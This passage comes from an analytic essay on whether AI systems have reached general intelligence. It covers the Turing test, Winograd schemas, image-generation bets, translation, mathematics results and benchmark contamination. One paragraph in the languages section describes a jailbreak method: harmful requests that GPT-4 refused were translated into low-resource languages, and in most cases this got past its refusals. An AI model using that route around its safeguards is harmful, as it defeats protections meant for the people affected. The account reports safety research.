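Interrogators who guessed at random would pick the machine as the human 50% of the time. With the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked significantly more often than that in both groups, so people found it more convincing than the real humans. Without the persona, the students could usually spot it. Turing's prediction only required the machine to fool people 30% of the time. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 both did that overall even without a persona, about 25 years later than he expected.

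ELIZA did about as well on the test as GPT-4o, which can write programs and explain chemistry. If the test measured intelligence, ELIZA should have done much worse. Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they didn't expect an AI to behave like that.

The persona also included not knowing much about the world and not pretending to. This was sensible, because interrogators who judged someone human for not knowing something were right more often than most. GPT-4.5 therefore had to hide the wide knowledge that is one of the main reasons people call such models general. Turing foresaw some of this when he suggested that a machine playing the game should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

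Few interrogators looked for general intelligence. They made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They were most often right when they said something strange or told the model to ignore its instructions, but they rarely tried either. Jones and Bergen concluded that the Turing test measures how humanlike a machine seems and is not a direct test of intelligence.

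"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues that GPT-4.5 did not win only by superficial tricks, because to win a round it had to seem more human than a real person. But the person could also lose for a superficial reason, such as writing dull replies.

Results from other versions of the Turing test vary. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% when it was a model. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, the best version of GPT-4 convinced people it was human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for humans.

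People can still dispute both the result and its meaning. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) distinguishes people who deny that language models have passed from people who accept that they have passed but deny that this makes them intelligent. Better experiments can settle whether the models have passed, but not whether passing makes them intelligent.

#### A two-hour version

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed on a much harder version of the Turing test before any language model could take it. Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

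Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as those of two of the three people. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third member chooses the judges and makes rules to prevent cheating.

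Two hours is long enough to teach someone a new game, come back to an earlier answer or discuss one subject in detail. Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, they gave a computer an 85% chance of passing by the deadline.

Kurzweil's rules describe a pass as a demonstration of human-level intelligence. If a model wins the bet for him, enthusiasts will be able to say that it met a demanding standard set in 2002. Passing the five-minute test doesn't meet that standard, although it does fulfill Turing's prediction.

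#### Why the result made little news

Béchard writes that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test in 2025 barely made the news, and takes this as a sign that people had moved the goalposts. But *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, says that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Levesque was already trying to replace it in 2010, when no machine was close to passing, so people who rejected it then were not doing so to avoid calling GPT-4.5 intelligent.

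### Winograd schemas

Levesque wanted a test that was easy to mark and hard to pass by trickery. In his best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader has to say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", the answer becomes the suitcase.

Such pairs are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published the first example in 1972. Because only a word or two changes between the sentences, a simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one right and the other wrong. Levesque also tried to exclude pairs that a program could solve by association. For example, he would not allow a question about whether a racing car or a school bus was going "fast", because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

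People seem to solve the trophy example by knowing how objects fit into containers. Levesque and his colleagues thought a machine would need the same knowledge, and that a machine able to use it would probably know a great deal more. For several years the test looked as hard as they had hoped, and in a 2016 competition no program did much better than chance.

Language models then improved quickly. GPT-2 reached 70.7% in February 2019, a system by Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% in May, and another group's system reached 90.1% in November.

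*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the test had failed to measure common sense. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped create the test and had expected a successful program to have common sense. Their change of position after programs succeeded looks like a clear example of moving the goalposts.

There were good reasons to doubt that passing the Winograd Schema Challenge would show intelligence, and some researchers raised them early. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would lead clever engineers to find tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably crack it with the right resources. Kocijan, who later did so, was a graduate student at the time. In 2012 Craig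 Boutilier asked the test's creators whether a pass would convince them that a machine was intelligent.

Kocijan and colleagues also explained that they had wrongly assumed that, because people use common sense to work out pronouns, a machine must do so too. A model trained specifically on pronoun puzzles might learn about large objects and small containers in a form it could use only for those puzzles. The schemas also left out large parts of common sense, and only one of them involved reasoning about what somebody else knows or believes.

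However, their argument has a gap. They wrote that there was little evidence that the successful models had reliable common sense, which is different from showing that the models lacked it. Someone who rejects a test after a machine passes it should be able to point to related problems that the machine gets wrong.

Kocijan and colleagues did suggest better tests, such as having a machine read a long document and answer open-ended questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day. The suggestions included no pass mark, so this isn't a clear pass, but anyone who agreed with them in 2022 ought to count it in the models' favour.

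### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck described the AI effect in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field. Whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said it wasn't thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler put it more bluntly: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter made a version of Tesler's remark famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. According to Béchard, Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss what machines can do as merely mechanical to keep human beings special.

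Some experimental evidence supports that explanation. In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin reported an experiment comparing people who had just read about advances in AI with people who had read about something else. The first group rated distinctively human traits, such as having a personality, as more essential to being human.

This suggests that news about AI can change what people consider essential to being human. But the experiments did not examine what people think a machine must do to count as intelligent. A person could come to care more about personality and still judge machines by the same standard as before.

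Hofstadter's record shows why the AI effect is hard to diagnose from the outside. He complained about people who kept redefining intelligence, but he also rejected the Winograd challenge. He did so eight years before a machine passed it, so he can't have been reacting to the machine's success.

The timing of an objection is therefore useful evidence, as is what the critic says next. A critic who accepts a test, sees a machine pass it and then calls the task "just statistics", without naming anything the machine still gets wrong, is probably avoiding the conclusion. The critic is more likely to be correcting a mistake if people saw the test's flaw beforehand, and if the critic can name related tasks the machine fails and a new test it might pass.

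Chess is an easy case by this standard. Deep Blue couldn't play any other game, so Hofstadter was right to give up his old prediction. Dropping the Winograd schemas as a test of common sense was mostly a correction too, although the evidence that the models lacked common sense was thin.

Refusing to change a test would not solve the problem, because once a test is public and well known, engineers have a reason to build systems that do well on it, whether or not the systems improve at anything else. Hofstadter had warned Davis about this. So using a test from 2010 keeps critics from raising the standard later, but a pass in 2026 may mean less than it would have in 2010.

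### Asking the people who were there

Several observers from 1995 and 2010 have given their opinions on recent systems. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, published in 1995, was arguing by 2023 that AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel, co-wrote the 2023 paper that rated ChatGPT as only "Emerging AGI". Goertzel was unimpressed by GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

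They are imperfect substitutes for someone arriving directly from 2010. They saw the models improve year by year, which may have made each advance seem less remarkable, but they also had time to find out what the models did badly. A person from 2010 would probably be more amazed, and would need several weeks of testing to know as much. Goertzel's opinion is at least consistent with the test he proposed in 2012, because no model has yet gone through university as a student.

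## What image generation, languages and competition mathematics turned out to show

Hofstadter once guessed that championship chess required general intelligence, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. People made similar guesses about drawing whatever a sentence describes, speaking many languages and solving hard mathematics. AI systems can now do much of all three, so it is possible to check whether they also have the broader abilities people expected to accompany these skills.

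### Pictures from descriptions

#### A separate kind of model

An image generator is usually a separate kind of model from a language model, although ChatGPT looks like one system when it writes a story and then illustrates it. *A Friendly Face* (2023) describes the two parts of DALL-E 2, which OpenAI showed in April 2022. The first converted the caption into a list of numbers summarising what a matching picture should look like, and the second converted that list into a picture.

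Both parts of DALL-E 2 were diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to data and teach a network to remove it. To make a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise a little at a time, guided by the caption. DALL-E 2 did not predict the next word in a text and could not hold a conversation.

Companies joined language models and image models in stages. In 2023 OpenAI put DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT, where the language model could rewrite a user's request before passing it to the image model. In March 2025 it built image generation into GPT-4o, which OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes as a single network for text, sound and images. OpenAI (2025) described DALL-E as a diffusion model and the new generator as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model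 produces text. The first DALL-E, a version of GPT-3, had worked in a similar way.

DALL-E 2's successes and failures in 2022 were evidence about image models and showed little about what GPT-3 could do, although people often discussed the two as if they were the same system.

#### Prompts that relate several objects

DALL-E 2's pictures of things like an astronaut on a horse suggested that it had compositionality, the ability to understand a whole from its parts and how they fit together. Someone with this ability who understands "a tiger chasing a rabbit" also understands "a rabbit chasing a tiger", even if they have never come across it. Altman tweeted "AGI is gonna be wild" shortly after the release.

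Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, quoted that tweet and doubted that the system was progress towards AGI. They gave it fourteen captions that were deliberately harder than the ones in circulation, and it made ten pictures for each. At least one picture was completely right for five of the captions, but all ten were never right for any caption.

DALL-E 2 was good at including the things a caption named, but bad at showing the relations between them. One caption had a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. Every picture contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none got more than one of the relations right. When the caption said that an old man was talking to his parents, none of the pictures showed two even older people. The system did draw a New England maple tree in January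 without leaves, which the testers had thought might be difficult.

Marcus and colleagues pointed out that the right standard depends on the use. An artist who wants ideas can pick the best of ten pictures, but that success rate would be unacceptable in a system that had to be safe. The fourteen captions were chosen to find weaknesses, so they can't show how often the system failed in general.

A larger test had a similar result. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022), 169 people judged images generated from prompts about fifteen basic relations, such as one object being on another or one agent helping another. Only about 22% of the images matched their prompts.

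Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on DALL-E 3 with slightly reworded prompts in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", more than 80% of judgements were favourable, compared with under 40% for DALL-E 2. But DALL-E 3 did worse when the researchers swapped the roles, so that the rabbit chased the tiger, and worse still on most prompts that combined two relations.

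Fu and colleagues suspected that DALL-E 3 failed on scenes that were rare in its training data. They used a version of GPT-3 to estimate how likely each sentence was, and compared this with how well the pictures matched the sentences. The correlation was only 0.09, so rarity, at least measured this way, explains very little. Their finding that reversing the roles hurt performance is better evidence of a weakness in compositionality, because the original and reversed prompts contain exactly the same things.

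#### Scott Alexander's bet

In 2022 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had called GPT-2 a step towards general intelligence, predicted that ordinary progress would soon fix these problems. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of them. A reader called Vitor replied that the failure showed the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence. They bet $100 on five prompts:

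- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven is holding a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space who is holding a fox, with lipstick on the fox
- pixel art of a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball

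Alexander would win if the best model available on 1 June 2025 could draw at least three of them correctly in every detail, with ten tries at each. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead. Another Google model, Parti, got two right and a third on its eleventh try, one more than the bet allowed.

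Many readers thought Alexander was being generous, so Surge AI, a company that employs people to label data and rate AI outputs, had ten of its workers judge the pictures. Most of them accepted some of the cat pictures. They split five to five on the best llama, because what Alexander saw as a bell looked to some like a globe. None of them thought the last robot looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures alone, a useful check because someone who already knows the prompt tends to find what it describes. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox or a bell on the llama's tail.

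Alexander withdrew his claim and waited. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, describes the later rounds:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
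| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

Judges could still disagree in 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a forum post, gave Imagen 3 four out of five. GPT-4o's result was much harder to dispute because it got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won the bet and accepted the basketball as red, allowing for the picture's yellow tint.

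#### What the bet settled

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them or on similar pictures. He asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

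Alexander found that GPT-4o could not correctly draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected models to do better once they could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue. He admitted that he couldn't prove this.

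Marcus's frequent co-author Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, repeated 17 prompts that he had tried in November 2024, allowing two corrections each time. ChatGPT had failed on 11 of them in 2024, but GPT-4o failed on only four of those in July 2025. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but it still got the chain wrong when drawing a bicycle without wheels. These prompts were public too, but even the wrong pictures were mostly much closer to what he had asked for, which memorising a few famous prompts would not easily explain.

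Some of the old test cases have become jokes. Marcus titled a 2022 essay *Horse rides astronaut* because image generators given that description tended to put the astronaut on the horse. In April, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican on a bicycle. The picture also has a road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which the model added without being asked.

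#### Harder tests in 2026

GenEval, an automatic test of whether pictures match simple descriptions, has little room left to show improvement, since the best score has risen from 0.61 out of 1 in 2023 to about 0.90 now. That figure deserves some caution, because *SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) found practically no correlation between GenEval's ratings and those four people gave to 500 pictures. The paper's own automatic score did better, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.22, or 0.10 with unrounded average ratings.

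Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote 801 prompts that are hard to satisfy but easy to check, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat whose needle points to the setting sun. The grading program finds each die, draws a box around it and does the sum. It agreed with human judges on about 95% of questions. These are the shares of prompts for which each system got everything right:

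| System | All prompts | Prompts that need a calculation | Spatial and 3D prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9% | 6.5% | 18.4% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9% | 38.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting the prompt | 33.0% | 55.8% | 12.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the picture | 40.5% | 58.4% | 26.7% |

The researchers looked for prompts that image generators would fail on, so the low scores don't mean that the generators fail at most requests. The researchers also gave no human score for comparison, and most people would struggle to draw 23 dice that add up to 131.

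When a language model rewrote the prompt, it could choose the numbers on the dice beforehand, so the image model only had to draw them. The calculation score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, but the spatial score did not improve. Much of what looks like reasoning in a picture can therefore come from the language model, while the ability to arrange things in space remains weak. The best score came from a language model that drew its pictures with code, though the pictures looked worse.

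OpenAI has built this division of work into its products. ChatGPT Images 2.0 researches a prompt and plans the layout before drawing the image, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. By September 2026, people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026).

Researchers still disagree about how far this approach can go. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that the networks' basic design does not suit strict logic and that making them bigger can't fix this. The progress since 2022 doesn't refute them, because much of it came from adding a reasoning model and not just from size. But given that progress, failures on particular prompts are a poor guide to what the next system will be unable to do.

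Vitor had assumed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to draw the five scenes. GPT-4o drew them a few months before Hendrycks and colleagues scored its successor, GPT-5, at 57% of AGI, with a score of zero for long-term memory storage. The later failures suggest both that the task was easier than Vitor thought and that five prompts were too few to represent it. Marcus has since moved on to asking for labelled diagrams. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, he found a gear labelled as a brake and concluded that the system did not understand how a bicycle works, though he conceded that the average person couldn't have drawn the diagram either.

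### Languages

Translation once looked like a task that only a machine with broad knowledge could do. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could reliably translate "the box was in the pen", the sentence Browning and LeCun later borrowed, because choosing the right meaning of "pen" takes knowledge of the world. He thought fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible because any fact about the world might matter to some sentence.

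Machine translation became useful long before machines had such knowledge. In 2018 Hofstadter tested Google Translate, a system built only for translation, on an English passage about a couple who own two of everything, such as his car and her car. The French version lost the point because French possessives agree in gender with the thing owned, not the owner. A human translator would notice this and add a few words. Google Translate was already helping millions of people by then, so most translation evidently needed less understanding than Bar-Hillel had supposed.

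#### Translation that nobody trained

Language models raised the question again because their developers had not trained them to translate. OpenAI had tried to remove pages in other languages from GPT-2's training text, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes. Radford and colleagues measured GPT-2's translations in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human one. GPT-2 translated badly, but it was surprising that it could translate at all. It scored 11.5 from French into English and 5 from English into French, while the best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5 from French into English.

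GPT-3 translated much better, though again mostly in one direction. Given examples in the prompt, it scored 39.2 from French into English, above the 35.0 of the best specialised system that Brown and colleagues compared it with. From English into French it scored 32.6, compared with 45.6 for a specialised system. About 93% of the words in its training data were English. A model trained on far more English than French should write better English, so the gap fits the view that these abilities come from the training text.

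#### The Bengali claim

On 16 April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that one of Google's AI programs had adapted by itself after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language it had not been trained to know. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, said the program could now translate all of Bengali with very little prompting. Many people took this to mean that the program had taught itself a language from nothing.

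Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, checked the claim against Google's own paper on PaLM, the language model involved. The paper listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. That sounds like almost nothing, but the whole amounted to 780 billion tokens, so the Bengali part was

$$0.00026 \times 780{,}000{,}000{,}000 \approx 203{,}000{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

This is enough to fill several hundred books. PaLM had read a good deal of Bengali before anyone prompted it.

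Google replied that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in Bengali, but that nobody had trained it to translate or to answer questions in the language. That fairly describes a real ability, which GPT-2 also showed with French, but it is a much smaller claim than the one viewers heard. Nobody would be surprised if a person who had read several hundred books in Bengali and several hundred thousand in English could translate between them.

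A fairer way to test whether a model can learn a new language is to use one that is nearly absent from the web. Kalamang, spoken in western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a Kalamang grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, all in the prompt. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but it was clearly worse than that person at translating from Kalamang into English.

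The broadcast had wrongly attributed this ability to PaLM. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) then examined which materials had helped. Almost all of the benefit came from the example sentences and their translations in the prompt. The models tested made little use of the grammar explanations that a human student would study.

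#### The gap between languages

GPT-4 answered questions less accurately in some languages than in others. In 2023 OpenAI tested it on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and it answered about 86% correctly in English, 73% in Bengali and 62% in Telugu. It must have known many facts in English that it could not use in Telugu, although machine translation of the questions may have caused some of the errors.

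The gap has narrowed greatly for widely spoken languages. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored about 91% in Spanish and 89% in Bengali on professionally translated versions of the test. In Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in West Africa, it scored about 81%, giving roughly twice as many wrong answers as in Spanish.

Other models had wider gaps. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan et al., 2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 harder questions in 29 languages and found differences of up to 24.3 percentage points between languages with a lot of training text and those with little. Multiple-choice questions probably understate these gaps, since they don't require a model to write anything. Company claims about language can also concern something narrower than knowledge, such as drawing text. OpenAI's Images 2.0 reportedly renders text in any script, including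 Bengali, with about 99% accuracy, but a model can draw the letters of a sentence correctly without being able to compose the sentence well.

GPT-4's refusals also failed to carry over reliably from English to other languages. In 2023 researchers at Brown University took harmful requests that GPT-4 refused in English and translated them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For about 79% of the requests, at least one translation got through. A person who refuses to explain in English how to make a bomb would also refuse in Zulu, but GPT-4 could work in both languages without applying the same judgement in both. The researchers tested an early version of GPT-4, and OpenAI had advance notice of the result.

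Current models can translate Bar-Hillel's sentence and explain the two meanings of "pen", so they have much of the knowledge he thought translation required. They can also converse on almost any subject. But they still show their knowledge more reliably in some languages than in others. A model that writes good Yoruba may give a less sound answer in Yoruba than in English, so fluency in a language is weaker evidence of being able to think in it for a model than for a person.

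### Competition mathematics

#### Forecasts and the MATH benchmark

Dan Hendrycks, who later led the work on a score for AGI, published MATH with colleagues in 2021. It is a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions that require some ingenuity, not just a standard method. The language models of the time solved between 3% and 7% of them. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

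Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if scores kept rising with size at the same rate, a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. That is more than 10²³ times the size of GPT-3. They concluded that mathematical reasoning would probably need new methods, not just bigger models.

That August, Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers behind MATH, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score on it. They expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought even this rate of progress was fast, and wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that solved more than half the problems.

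Google announced Minerva at the end of June 2022. It had about 540 billion weights (5.4 × 10¹¹) and scored 50.3%. The forecasters had been wrong by almost 38 percentage points within a year, and the size calculation had been wrong by a factor of about 10²³.

Minerva was PaLM with further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It wrote out its working before it answered. Google had it solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, which raised its score above the 33.6% it reached without voting. This works because correct attempts give the same answer, while wrong ones tend to give different answers. If 34 of 100 attempts are right and no wrong answer appears more than ten times, the right answer is the most common.

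Hendrycks and colleagues were partly right, since the improvement required new methods and not just larger models. But the methods were simple, and none of them needed the explicit systems for handling symbols and rules that some critics thought necessary. By the end of 2024 the best models scored above 90%, higher than the olympiad medallist.

#### From answers to proofs

MATH scores depend only on the final answer, so a model can earn credit for a lucky guess or faulty reasoning. Proofs are a stricter test because every step has to hold. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov and colleagues, March 2025) tested leading models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, before any model could have trained on them. Experienced judges marked the proofs out of 42.

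Every model in the first round scored below 5%, including some that did very well in contests that require only a numerical answer. The models skipped crucial steps, called them obvious, or assumed what they had to prove. They also nearly always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't found a proof. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out days later, scored about 25%.

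Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal, which about one contestant in ten received. The olympiad's markers graded Google's answers, and three former medallists graded OpenAI's.

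In July 2025, the public could not use either of the models that had reached gold-medal level. When the team behind the American test tried the models that people could use, the best one scored 31% on the same olympiad, too low for a bronze medal.

The spring results supported critics who said that models could score well on short-answer problems without being able to write proofs. The summer results showed, only months later, that language models could learn to write them.

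#### Research mathematics in 2026

An olympiad problem has a known solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. Nobody knows whether an open research problem has a manageable solution, and the best people in the field may have tried to solve it for decades. In 2023 Bubeck said that proving an unknown theorem would unambiguously show that a model could discover something.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and tilting the square into a diamond whose short diagonal is also one unit gives five. For very large numbers of points, Erdős thought the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements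 in which it grows faster than that. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error.

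A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. Their positions determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Mathematicians had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis for more than a century and a half, so the result cannot be explained as the recall of a published proof.

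These results show that, in mathematics at least, AI has now done work that very few people in history could match. They settle the question Bubeck raised. Chen and colleagues' February judgement, which credited models with expert-level performance but not revolutionary discoveries, is now out of date.

#### How far the ability extends

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be excellent evidence that a person could learn, choose which questions to pursue and remember what had failed, because they would have spent years doing all three. It would be weaker evidence of those abilities in a machine. OpenAI's staff chose the 4,000 problems, for example, and a model can solve a problem in a single session without retaining anything from it.

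Mathematics also suits the way companies now train these models. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A computer can check a proof with little computing and almost no risk of error. No program can check as reliably whether a lawyer has given wise advice or a manager has hired the right person, so developers can't simply repeat the method for that kind of work.

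Some of the ability carries over to other tasks. Writing out the working, trying several approaches and checking for errors also help with programming, science and even planning a picture of dice. But GPT-6 Astra, which could turn the proposed Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, got only about a quarter of GenOlympiad's spatial prompts right when it drew them with code. Most people would have expected a machine to draw the compass and the sunset correctly long before it could handle a proof like that.

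## Does success on many tests predict success on new tasks?

Language models do well on a very wide range of tests, and there are two main explanations. The models may have a general ability that they can apply to unfamiliar tasks, or their training may have covered so much that almost any test resembles something in it. Both explanations fit the same scores, so their supporters mostly disagree about how well the models will do on tasks unlike anything in the training data.

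If language models have general ability, their scores should hold up on questions written after their training ended, on familiar questions with unimportant details changed, and on tasks nobody has practised. If their success depends on having trained on similar questions, their scores should fall as the questions become less like the training data, even when people find the new questions no harder.

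Both explanations could be partly right, since a model can learn a real procedure, such as one for adding, that still fails on unusual cases.

### Problems published after the training data ended

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid, because developers train on much of the web and people post tests there.

GPT-4 gave an early sign that success on tests may not predict success on new tasks. Its training data mostly ended in 2021, and The Yale Review reports that it did exceptionally well on programming problems from before then and much worse on later ones. In March 2023 the programmer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, and none of ten recent ones. Twenty problems is a small sample, but the gap was as large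 as it could be. Both sets came from the site's easiest category, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain it.

Outsiders sometimes suspect contamination but can't confirm it. OpenAI's o3 model answered more than a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Science News reported that OpenAI had helped pay for the test and had access to its questions while developing o3. That access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the questions, but outsiders couldn't rule it out.

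The best models can now solve new programming problems. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. The organisers had written the problems for the event, so the models could not have memorised the answers. However, the models had been trained on many contest problems, so the result shows that they could solve new problems of a familiar type.

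### Altered school mathematics

In October 2024 researchers at Apple, led by Iman Mirzadeh, published a study of GSM8K, a popular set of more than eight thousand school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and used a computer to make 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models did slightly worse on the new versions. GPT-4o lost less than one percentage point, while one small model lost about nine.

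The researchers then added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In the example that The Yale Review quotes, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The size of the kiwis makes no difference, so the answer is

$$44 + 58 + 2 \times 44 = 190.$$

Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Irrelevant remarks like the one about the kiwis' size lowered scores by about 17 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview, 32 for GPT-4o and 65 for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The researchers concluded that the models were imitating steps they had seen in training rather than reasoning.

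Critics pointed out that most of the small drops from changing names and numbers could be due to chance, and that some of the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. An OpenAI researcher thought better prompts would fix many of the failures. The study also did not test people on the altered problems, and some schoolchildren would probably subtract the five kiwis too, because they know that numbers in a word problem are usually there for a reason.

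The criticisms weaken the first part of the study more than the second. Chance can't explain a drop of 32 points, and a model that needs a warning about irrelevant remarks is less dependable than its original score suggests. But the study's conclusion about reasoning went too far. The drops varied widely between models and were smallest for o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through problems step by step. This looks more like a weakness that developers can reduce than a complete inability to reason.

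All of these models are now old, and no well-known repeat of the study has tested the leading models of 2026. The kiwi problem has become famous, so a correct answer to it would now show very little. A fair repeat would need new templates and distractions.

### Whether one ability lies behind the scores

Another way to look for general ability is to compare many models across many tests. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for the correlations. With a single common factor, it describes the scores like this:

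$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *x* is the score of model *i* on test *j*, rescaled so that each test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model's position on the common factor is *g*, λ (lambda) is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is everything else that affects the score. If a test's λ is 0.8, the common factor accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in its scores.

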